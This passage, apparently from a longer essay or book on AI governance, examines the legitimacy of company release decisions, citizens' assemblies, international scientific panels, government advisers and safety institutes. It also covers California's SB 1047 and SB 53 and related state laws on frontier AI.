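Of these acts, releasing a model most needs a justification that outsiders can accept. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level for hacking ability in its own safety framework. Two days later it began releasing the model, with safeguards that make the public version refuse advanced hacking requests. OpenAI set the scale, measured the model and judged the safeguards sufficient. Customers could decline to use Astra, but people whose computers were attacked with it would have no such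 choice.

Altman defended a permissive approach in an interview that Austin quotes, saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Societies do accept some deaths in exchange for the benefits of cars. But legislatures set the speed limits and require drivers to carry insurance, and a car maker doesn't decide alone how many deaths are acceptable. Altman may be right that the benefits of AI justify some harm, but his company has no authority to decide that for everyone else.

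People whom an unreleased model might have helped also lose out, but their complaint is weaker because a company ordinarily owes nobody a product it has not yet sold.

### A citizens' assembly

If neither companies nor researchers have the right to set the pace of AI development for everyone, ordinary citizens might. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

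Landemore and Tang begin with why even willing companies don't slow down. They see two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, and the second serves as the excuse for the first. They think each race is close to a *stag hunt*. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. All of them prefer the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only if he doubts the others. Many people would instead describe each race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the others do.

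Some invented numbers show how much depends on trust. Suppose there are six developers. Each gets 10 if all of them hold back, 0 if it holds back while anyone else races, and 4 if it races, whatever the others do. If *p* is the chance that all five others hold back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and a developer should do it only if

10*p* > 4, or *p* > 0.4.

If a developer gives each of the five others an independent 90% chance of holding back, *p* is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the developer should hold back too. At 80% each, *p* falls to about 0.33 and the developer should race, even though it would still prefer a shared slowdown. In this example, better evidence about one another would be enough for the developers to slow down without being forced.

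Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown needs verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The embedded evaluators could supply some of the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so the evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The assembly would not serve the interests of any company or country.

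Their argument depends on everyone preferring a shared slowdown to winning. If Trump meant what he said, the American government may prefer to win, in which case a trusted witness would change little. The companies fit the stag hunt better if their leaders' statements since July are sincere.

Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, which appeared before the proposal, raises a different objection to such assemblies. It criticises the enthusiasm in AI circles for panels of citizens chosen to resemble the public, drawing on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who compared this kind of representation to a map. Such a panel can indicate what the public might think, but the public has not authorised it to act on its behalf. Nor can the public hold the panel to account afterwards, since it will probably have disbanded by the time people hear of a conclusion they dislike.

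The blog argues that this suits companies rather well. In 2023 OpenAI invited proposals for democratic ways to decide how its AI should behave, for example when it discusses public figures, but the results would not bind the company. The list of questions left out those that affected its profits, such as who decides when to release a new model. A company can hand over decisions it finds awkward, ignore any answers it dislikes, and still claim that it consulted the public. The blog's author accepts that many people working on such projects are idealists.

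Landemore and Tang escape part of this criticism, because no company would run their assembly and it would deliberate on the pace of development itself, on which the companies' profits depend. But they insist that the assembly be independent of governments, which makes the other part worse, since no elected body would have appointed it or could remove its members. That matters little if the assembly only reports whether companies are keeping their promises, because its reports need to be believed but not obeyed. In the title of their essay, though, they propose that the people *set* the pace, which means binding companies and everyone waiting for their products. For that, the assembly would need an elected body that could turn its advice into law or reject it, as the citizens' board in Cambridge had in 1977. No elected body covers the whole world, so in practice each country's legislature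 would have to decide whether to adopt the assembly's recommendations.

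## Scientific advice to governments

Safety researchers advise governments on AI through international panels, research institutes and government laboratories, and as staff on loan from outside government. Some of this advice appears in reports that anyone can read and dispute, but the rest reaches officials in private, and outsiders see only the policy that follows. Governments formally make the decisions in both cases, but it is much easier to judge how freely they made them when the advice is public.

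### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where attending countries asked for a shared scientific report on advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who had won computing's Turing Award, to chair it. According to the UK government (2025), Britain's AI institute would run the secretariat until the countries agreed on a permanent international home for it. An interim edition came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

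Governments nominate advisers to the report but do not write it. For the 2026 edition, the advisory panel had one seat each for 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. More than 30 writers produced the text. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a combined draft then went to the panel, to a group of senior scientists, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers used the comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer had a veto.

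Bengio, the chair, has a good deal of power over the text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the procedure for the first report, gave him the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. Panel members who still objected to a near-final draft could have their objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government said the procedure's principles drew on practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so they have far more control over those summaries than over Bengio's report.

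Many of the panel's members are officials. The July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes chief scientific advisers, ministry staff and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, as well as professors and a senior executive of Sony. The officials can warn their governments about what is coming and tell Bengio where he will meet resistance.

The 2024 rules also required reports to be neutral on policy and make no policy recommendations, and the 2026 edition says that it makes no specific ones. Readers sometimes miss this. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the sustainable development institute IISD, says that the report "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk. An engineer can say that several safeguards together fail less often than one without favouring any law, but the summary's headline makes such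 advice sound like a policy programme.

Bengio has policy views of his own. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and he has testified to the US Senate. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, published when the 2026 edition came out, he said that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Speaking as a researcher, not as chair, he then argued that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. The distinction is honest, but few ministers will think of his two roles separately.

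Any chair who knows the subject will probably have opinions about it, so including people who disagree with him is a better protection against bias than looking for a neutral chair. The report does this to some extent. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of such warnings. The report also names its contributors and their employers, so readers can check for shared biases.

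### The United Nations panel

The UN has since set up a second body, with a broader remit and a more formal appointment process. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends a list and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose any conflicts of interest. The panel may not deal with military AI, and it writes a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

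The UN General Assembly adopted these terms without a vote in August 2025. In February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained and objected to Russia's nominee, saying he helped manage a large state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

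The panel is more accountable than most scientific advisers. Its co-chairs appear before the Assembly up to twice a year, and the Assembly can decide whether to continue the arrangement when it reviews its digital policy. This meets all three parts of Bovens's definition, at least formally. The panel's accountability to voters is weak, though, because many governments in the Assembly do not answer to voters. That would matter a great deal if the panel made rules, but it only reports evidence, so the accuracy of that evidence matters more.

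The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) names the co-chairs as Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, and Bengio. Bengio is therefore a leader of two international assessments that governments might have checked against each other. If he misjudges something, both may well contain the same mistake.

The American government has largely stopped taking part. The Commerce Department's lawyer was on the panel for Bengio's safety report in July 2025, but the 2026 edition lists no American nominee, and the government declined to back it. Neither the report's rules nor the UN panel's could compel the government to take part or back the report. The European Union's scientific panel can formally alert a regulator to a dangerous model, but Bengio's report and the UN panel have no comparable power.

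### Why an estimate does not settle a policy

The rule against recommendations relies on a division of labour. Scientists estimate how likely a harm is, and governments decide what to do about it.

Suppose a government is considering whether to restrict a type of AI model. Let *p* be the probability that the model will cause a disaster if the government does nothing, and assume for now that the restriction would certainly prevent it. *F* is the cost of restricting the model needlessly. *M* is how much worse an unprevented disaster is than a prevented one. The government can make two mistakes. If it restricts, it wastes *F* with probability 1 − *p*. If it doesn't, it loses *M* with probability *p*. Restricting is the better choice when

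*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If one government thinks a missed disaster is 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, it should restrict a model when the probability of disaster is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If another thinks the disaster is only 9 times as bad, its threshold is 10%. Suppose scientists tell both governments that the probability is 5%, and both believe them. Let *F* be the harm from a needless restriction. For the first government, doing nothing has an expected harm of 0.05 × 99*F* = 4.95*F*, against 0.95*F* for restricting, so it should restrict. For the second, the expected harm is 0.45*F* for doing nothing and still 0.95*F* for restricting, so it should leave the model alone. Neither government has made a scientific mistake; they choose opposite policies because they weigh the two errors differently.

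Experts can also help assess the factual assumption that the restriction works. If it prevented only half of the disasters at the same cost, both thresholds would double, to 2% and 20%. An honest adviser should tell a government how well a proposed rule would work as well as how dangerous the technology is, because an estimate of danger alone can make a useless rule look necessary.

Scientists can measure parts of *F* and *M*, such as lost income or likely deaths, but people have to decide how much each part counts. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) takes an example from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found the study of technological risk. One accident disables one person for a year, and another disables 365 people for a day each, so the total number of lost days is the same. Under what Starr called an individual value system,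 the first accident is worse, because each further day of disability harms the same person more than the day before. A government cannot use measurement to decide whether it should count harm in this way.

Starr thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends once she has quantified the risks. Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have gone well past this point. Legislatures never set how much risk from AI the public should bear, so technologists chose levels themselves. The criticism applies to a company that defines a dangerous level of hacking ability and then decides that its own safeguards are good enough, but not to Bengio's report, which leaves the choice of acceptable risk to governments. Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse "AI safety" proponents of hurrying AI into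 military use, a charge that doesn't fit most of the researchers who signed appeals for a slowdown.

Starr did not quite keep to his own rule, either. He recommended an upper limit on the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, because people accept that much risk in everyday life. Regulators could have chosen another number, but his recommendation rests on a judgement that people should accept the same risk from a power station as from daily life. Many would disagree, since they choose to drive a car but do not choose to live near a reactor.

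### Values in the evidence

A deeper objection to the division of labour is that scientists cannot even supply *p* without making value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument for this in 1953. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People reasonably demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

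Tests of AI models often raise this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that the models would help novices to make biological weapons. Someone could have written just as accurately that the tests had not shown that the models would help novices do this. The first wording puts the burden of proof on those who think a model is safe, and the second on those who think it is dangerous. Choosing between them means deciding which mistake is worse, so it still requires judging *F* and *M*, even before anyone has estimated *p*.

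Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others act on it. Rudner had already considered this reply and objected that a scientist who settles on a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports that probability.

Jeffrey's answer works well when there is plenty of data, since careful people will then arrive at nearly the same number. It works less well for AI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimates of the risk of extinction were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among skilled forecasters. A government with a threshold of 1% would restrict AI only if it believed the experts, so whoever decides which figure goes into the summary comes close to deciding the policy.

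Choosing what a report covers also involves values. The 2025 edition of the safety report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio consulted people first and gave sensible reasons, including that the UN panel would cover a wider field. But a minister who reads only his report will learn much more about biological weapons than about welfare offices wrongly cutting off payments. Critics of the Asilomar conference made the same complaint about its agenda.

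Even the way a report describes uncertainty can favour one side. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a similar problem online, that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. This version includes the risk of waiting but not the risk of acting too soon.

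Scientific advice is still valuable, and not every estimate is a disguised opinion, but "we only report the facts" is a weaker defence than it sounds. Advisers can give ranges, explain who disagrees and why, and say which kind of mistake they tried harder to avoid. Officials can say in advance how sure scientists should be before a report calls a danger established, so that the standard comes from someone voters can remove.

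### Fellows and drafters

Readers can argue with the safety report because they can see it, but advice given inside a government office usually leaves no document for them to read. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit with funding from Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards the catastrophic risks that worried Open Philanthropy and away from the harms AI was already causing. Horizon replied that it did not direct the fellows' work and that the programme did not exist to serve its funders' agenda.

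Horizon's reply is reasonable for any single fellow. The member of Congress decides whether to take her, assigns her work, and can ignore her or end her placement. Voters can remove the member. The fellow may also be the only person in the office who knows how developers train a model. Congress has few such people partly because in 1995 it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science.

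The reply is weaker for the programme as a whole. A busy office with no money for an AI specialist will gladly take one whom somebody else pays, and it will choose from the candidates it is offered. The donor can therefore affect which worries congressional staff raise in meetings without giving any instructions. The same is true when the money comes from industry. In December 2023 Politico reported that companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had helped to pay, through a scientific society, for another group of AI fellows in Congress.

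Congress could deal with both problems by paying for its own experts. If it doesn't, it could publish who pays each fellow and which bills she works on, so that a company or campaign group on the other side knows to ask for a hearing.

The same problem is greater when advisers help draft policy. RAND described its part in Biden's order on AI as initial recommendations, and Buchanan said that he answered only to the President and senior staff. If both accounts are accurate, the right person made every formal decision, but the public had no chance to comment on the text before Biden signed it.

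This is normal for an executive order. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) explains that a 1946 law requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules and take comments before the rules come into force. The President is not an agency and can issue an order immediately. Advisers who want to avoid public argument therefore have a reason to prefer an order to a rule. Companies and citizens could later object in writing to the detailed reporting duty, when the Commerce Department proposed regular reports on large training runs in September 2024.

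### Safety researchers in government institutes

Some researchers have gone further and taken government jobs. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, mainly to test advanced models. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. In April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the American institute. Christiano had led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people want, then founded a nonprofit research group.

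His appointment was contentious. The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency known for neutral measurement. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some NIST staff opposed his expected appointment because they feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. Their concern was reasonable as a matter of appearances, since people trust a measuring agency partly because they do not know what its staff hope to find. But a secretary whom the President had chosen and the Senate had confirmed was entitled to make the appointment, and critics knew who was responsible for it.

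These posts carried less power than their titles suggest. The British government said from the start that its institute was not a regulator. In August 2024 the American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model. The researchers did have influence over how governments measure danger. If an institute's staff are the only officials who can interpret a test, a minister will find it hard to reject their interpretation, as with any technical advice.

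An episode in 2026 showed how little power the British researchers had to demand access to American models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, says that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release. The administration withdrew the request in October. British ministers oversee the institute and answer to Parliament for it, so its mandate is sound. But it can test an American company's unreleased model only if the company agrees, and the company may put the US government's wishes first.

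### The order's revocation

When President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, RAND, the fellows and the researchers at NIST could not protect the reporting duty, which suggests that they had not controlled American AI policy. The Commerce Department had not finished its reporting rule, and the president needed only his signature to revoke the order on which it depended. In June 2025 the department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities. Britain had already renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute that February, to reflect a narrower interest in crime and national security.

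The test proves that the presidency held the authority, but it reveals little about how carefully Biden's staff had judged the drafts they were given. Even a president who signs whatever his advisers give him has the power to sign something else, and so does his successor. The order was also unusually easy to undo. If the same clauses had been in an act of Congress, Trump would have needed majorities in both houses to repeal them, and who wrote them would have mattered for much longer.

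Some of the researchers' influence outlasted the order, because state legislators had put its threshold of 10²⁶ operations into their own bills, which Trump's decision did not affect. The legislators could have chosen another number, and their decision to copy this one suggests that a figure from a federal document is convenient for a legislature with few technical staff, whether or not anyone there has examined it.

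### What governments did with public comments

The order also told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to ask the public for advice about models whose weights anyone can download. Aaronson and Moreno compared this consultation with two others, on Colombia's plan for adopting AI ethically and on Australia's approach to responsible AI. They sorted the published responses by sender and looked for signs that the governments had used them.

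| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 public |
| Individuals | 241 (74%) | 1 (1.4%) | 161 (36% of public responses) |
| Firms or private sector | 30 (9%) | 18 (25%) | 106 (24%) |
| Universities and research bodies | 25 (8%) | 42 (58%) | 66 (15%) |
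| What followed | A report that did not explain how comments had affected it | A final plan six days after comments closed | A response that matched concerns to planned measures |

Hardly anyone took part in the consultations. There was roughly one response per million people in the United States, one per 700,000 in Colombia and one per 50,000 in Australia. Australia probably did better because its consultation stayed open for two months and included a virtual town hall and eleven round tables. Colombia published its draft two days before its consultation opened but didn't attach it to the announcement, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it. In the United States, the NTIA publicized its consultation mostly through speeches in Washington and an official notice, and Aaronson and Moreno conclude that it heard from insiders. They can't be sure, because 81 of the 241 individuals who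 responded were anonymous.

Aaronson and Moreno judge that none of the three governments was responsive. That is fair for Colombia, whose final plan kept the structure and content of the draft and did not mark any changes. The ministry told them that it had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones, but it had only six days to do so. Their judgment seems harsh for Australia, which published what it had heard and what it would do, and named submissions it was answering. Australians had asked for better oversight, and one result was a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI.

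The American case is harder to judge. Anonymous commenters had strongly favoured open models, and the NTIA's report in July 2024 advised the government to monitor these models but not restrict them for the time being. This was roughly what the commenters wanted, but the agency may have reached the same view without them. It could have made their influence clear by explaining which comments it had accepted and why.

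Better publicity would not make a consultation equivalent to a vote, because respondents choose themselves. Governments could still ask them more suitable questions. The NTIA asked the public nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Few citizens can say how likely a downloaded model is to help someone make a weapon, but many more can say how long they would wait for a useful product if the delay made a disaster less likely. A government needs to know this to set its threshold.

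## California's AI safety bills and the 2026 elections

A bill in a state legislature leaves a better public record than private advice to officials, because the legislature publishes its text, its amendments and how each member voted. In 2024 a group led by an AI safety researcher helped write an AI safety bill in California. It passed both houses, but the governor vetoed it. The state senator who sponsored it then introduced a weaker bill, which became law a year after the veto. In 2026 that senator ran for Congress, as did a New York legislator who had written a similar law. The AI industry spent millions of dollars on the New York race.

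### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate in February 2024. The bill would have applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would also have covered some modified versions if a company spent at least $10 million modifying them, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It would have bound any company doing business in California.

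The bill, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, required developers to have a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut a model down promptly and completely before they began training it. According to a later summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers also had to assess the model's risks and adopt reasonable safeguards before release, subject to outside audits. The bill prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

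SB 1047 required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation led to harm, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for later violations. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi considered transparency the bill's main addition to existing law, since developers would have to publish their safety plans and explain their choices.

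The ban on unreasonably risky releases went further than requiring transparency. Under the bill, the developer would have decided first which risks were unreasonable, and a court would have decided if the attorney general sued. Courts have long decided what counts as reasonable care by drivers and doctors. Whatever the bill's other faults, it would have partly addressed the complaint that technologists choose the acceptable level of risk from AI because no legislature has done so.

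### The sponsors and the charge against Hendrycks

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsor is an outside group that proposes it, helps draft it and campaigns for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed three co-sponsors for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, is a computer scientist known for designing tests of AI models, so he counts as a technical safety researcher even in the strict sense.

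The committee named the sponsors in the analysis that senators read before voting, so nobody had to piece together the group's role from leaks and letters, as they did with RAND's role in Biden's order.

In July 2024, critics of SB 1047 pointed out that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that sells tools for testing and securing AI models. The bill would have required developers to undergo audits, and the critics argued that he stood to profit from demand he was helping to create. Hendrycks announced that he would give up his shares and stay on as an unpaid adviser. He said that he worked on AI safety for the public's benefit, and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to give up their stakes in AI companies.

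The charge was reasonable. Gray Swan might never have sold an audit, but legislators should know when someone drafting a requirement to buy a service owns part of a company that could sell it. The Senate had passed the bill in May, before the company became widely known, but the Assembly had not yet voted, and the Senate had to vote again on the amended text.

Giving up the shares removed his most direct financial interest, though his co-founders kept theirs. His challenge to the investors was fair, since they had far more money at stake than he did. But their larger conflict of interest didn't remove his, and legislators needed to know about both.

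### Scientists for and against

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell supported the bill in a joint letter with the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They thought its requirements were a bare minimum for a technology that might soon cause severe harm. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also asked the governor to sign it.

Eminent scientists opposed it too, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's main AI research team; and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose image database helped start the modern AI boom. LeCun thought the fear of catastrophe was speculative. Li argued in *Fortune* that developers would stop releasing model weights if the law held them responsible for how strangers used the models, and that this would most hurt universities and small companies, which depend on those releases.

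The final text partly addressed Li's concerns. It required developers to be able to turn off only the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), so they did not have to recall copies from other people's computers. Her worry about liability was harder to dismiss, because a developer could not know in advance which uses of its weights a court would later think it should have prevented.

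This dispute also involved commercial interests. Meta released model weights and would have had to comply with the bill, and Li was starting a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. Legislators who could not tell which scientists to trust could still ask what the bill would cost, who would pay, and whether a narrower version would be enough.

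### Amendments and votes

The bill changed a good deal in the legislature. An early version would have created a Frontier Model Division within the state government. Amendments proposed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have let this division change the definition of a covered model starting in 2027 and required outside audits starting in 2028. The division's staff would then have decided which companies the law applied to, much like the researcher at the Commerce Department.

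In August, Wiener accepted a further set of amendments, several of which Anthropic had asked for:

- The Frontier Model Division disappeared. The state's Government Operations Agency would update the thresholds instead, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.
- The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor safety practices alone, before any harm or imminent threat.
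- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm, a familiar legal standard. The earlier text had demanded "reasonable assurance" that they would prevent it.
- A false statement to the state would no longer count as perjury under the bill.

Anthropic then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Some safety advocates preferred the stronger version. Only legislators could vote on the changes, though the co-sponsors could object to them.

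The bill passed the Senate 32 to 1 in May, according to California Compute, a website that supported it. It passed the Assembly 49 to 15 in late August, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). The Senate then accepted the Assembly's amendments by more than three to one. Elon Musk supported the bill. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, warned that it would damage innovation. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, also opposed it.

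Two elected chambers had approved the text by large margins. The researchers had influenced what the legislators voted on, but anyone who wanted to stop the bill had months to read it, testify against it and lobby, as the companies did.

### The governor's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill defined dangerous models by their size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, so a large system doing something trivial would have to meet strict standards while a smaller one making important decisions about people would not.

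Newsom had a point about size, since even supporters of compute thresholds call them a crude measure of risk. But a law can start with the largest models and add others later, and every threshold leaves something out. His objection looks weaker still because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

He also asked for rules that followed from "empirical evidence and science". This is reasonable advice for writing a safety standard, but requiring such evidence before acting at all would be hard to reconcile with his refusal to wait for a catastrophe, because the most persuasive evidence of a catastrophic risk may not exist until the catastrophe happens.

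In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's co-sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development and promised to keep working on legislation. They had little other recourse, because overriding the veto required two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, where the bill had received 49. California legislators had not overridden any governor's veto for more than 40 years.

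The researchers had found a legislator to author the bill, helped to draft it and persuaded most of the legislature to vote for it, but Newsom vetoed it. Whether or not his reasons were good, Californians had elected him to make that decision.

### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked a group of experts to help California develop workable rules for AI. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former state supreme court justice.

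Li had just campaigned against the bill, so its supporters had reason to suspect that Newsom was choosing experts who would agree with him. The group did publish a draft in March 2025 and invited comments before it released its final report that June. It took no position on any particular bill, and its main recommendations were closer to SB 1047 than the suspicion would suggest:

- **Transparency.** Developers should disclose more about how they obtain data, keep their models secure and test them before release.
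- **Outside evaluation.** Independent researchers should be able to test models for flaws without fear that the company will sue them or cut off their access.
- **Whistleblowers.** The law should protect people who report dangers from inside a company.
- **Incident reporting.** Developers should report harmful events to the government, as airlines and makers of medical devices do.
- **Thresholds.** Legislators should not rely on computing power alone to decide whom a rule covers, and should be able to update the test as the technology changes.

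The group left out the idea that the state might forbid a release. Its co-leaders had no more of a mandate than Hendrycks, but an elected governor had asked for their advice, and their report was not binding. They also stated their conclusions in a form that both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 could use, and Wiener used them almost at once.

### SB 53

In January 2025 Wiener introduced a narrow bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. After the working group reported, he added rules on transparency and incidents. Newsom signed the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

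| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Risky models | No release if the risk of catastrophic harm is unreasonable | No ban, but a published report on the risks |
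| Shutdown | Developer must be able to turn the model off | No such duty |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | Developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 adopted the working group's advice on transparency, whistleblowers and incident reporting. It only partly followed the advice on thresholds, by adding a developer's revenue to the measure of computing power and requiring a state department to send the legislature recommended updates each year. It did less on outside evaluation. A developer has to explain how it uses outside evaluators but does not have to use any, and the law does not protect independent researchers from lawsuits.

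SB 53's fines are also much smaller. SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing power. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer subject to its main duties.

SB 53 requires a developer to write its own safety plan, including the level at which a model's abilities become dangerous, and then to follow it. The attorney general can enforce this promise to the public, unlike Anthropic's voluntary pledge to pause, but the company still decides what to promise.

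New York followed a similar course. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. The original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. When Illinois passed its own law in July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described all three states' laws as using the same core template.

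In both California and New York, a governor removed the provision that safety advocates valued most, the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, and kept the duty to disclose. This is evidence that politicians do more than sign rules written by safety researchers. The researchers did help put the subject on the agenda, which matters because a legislature has time for few subjects in a year.

### Who audits the developers

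The 2025 laws relied mainly on developers' own disclosures. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, but a company can withdraw such a promise. That same year, Illinois and California passed laws providing for outside auditors.

The Illinois law, SB 315, is the only one of the three state laws on frontier models that requires a yearly independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The audit requirement begins in 2028 and applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no state official has to approve the choice. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other,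 and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's transparency rules and its own published safety plan. If the plan sets a dangerously high limit on a model's hacking ability, the auditor can report that the developer stayed within the limit. The law gives the auditor no power to lower that limit or to stop any release.

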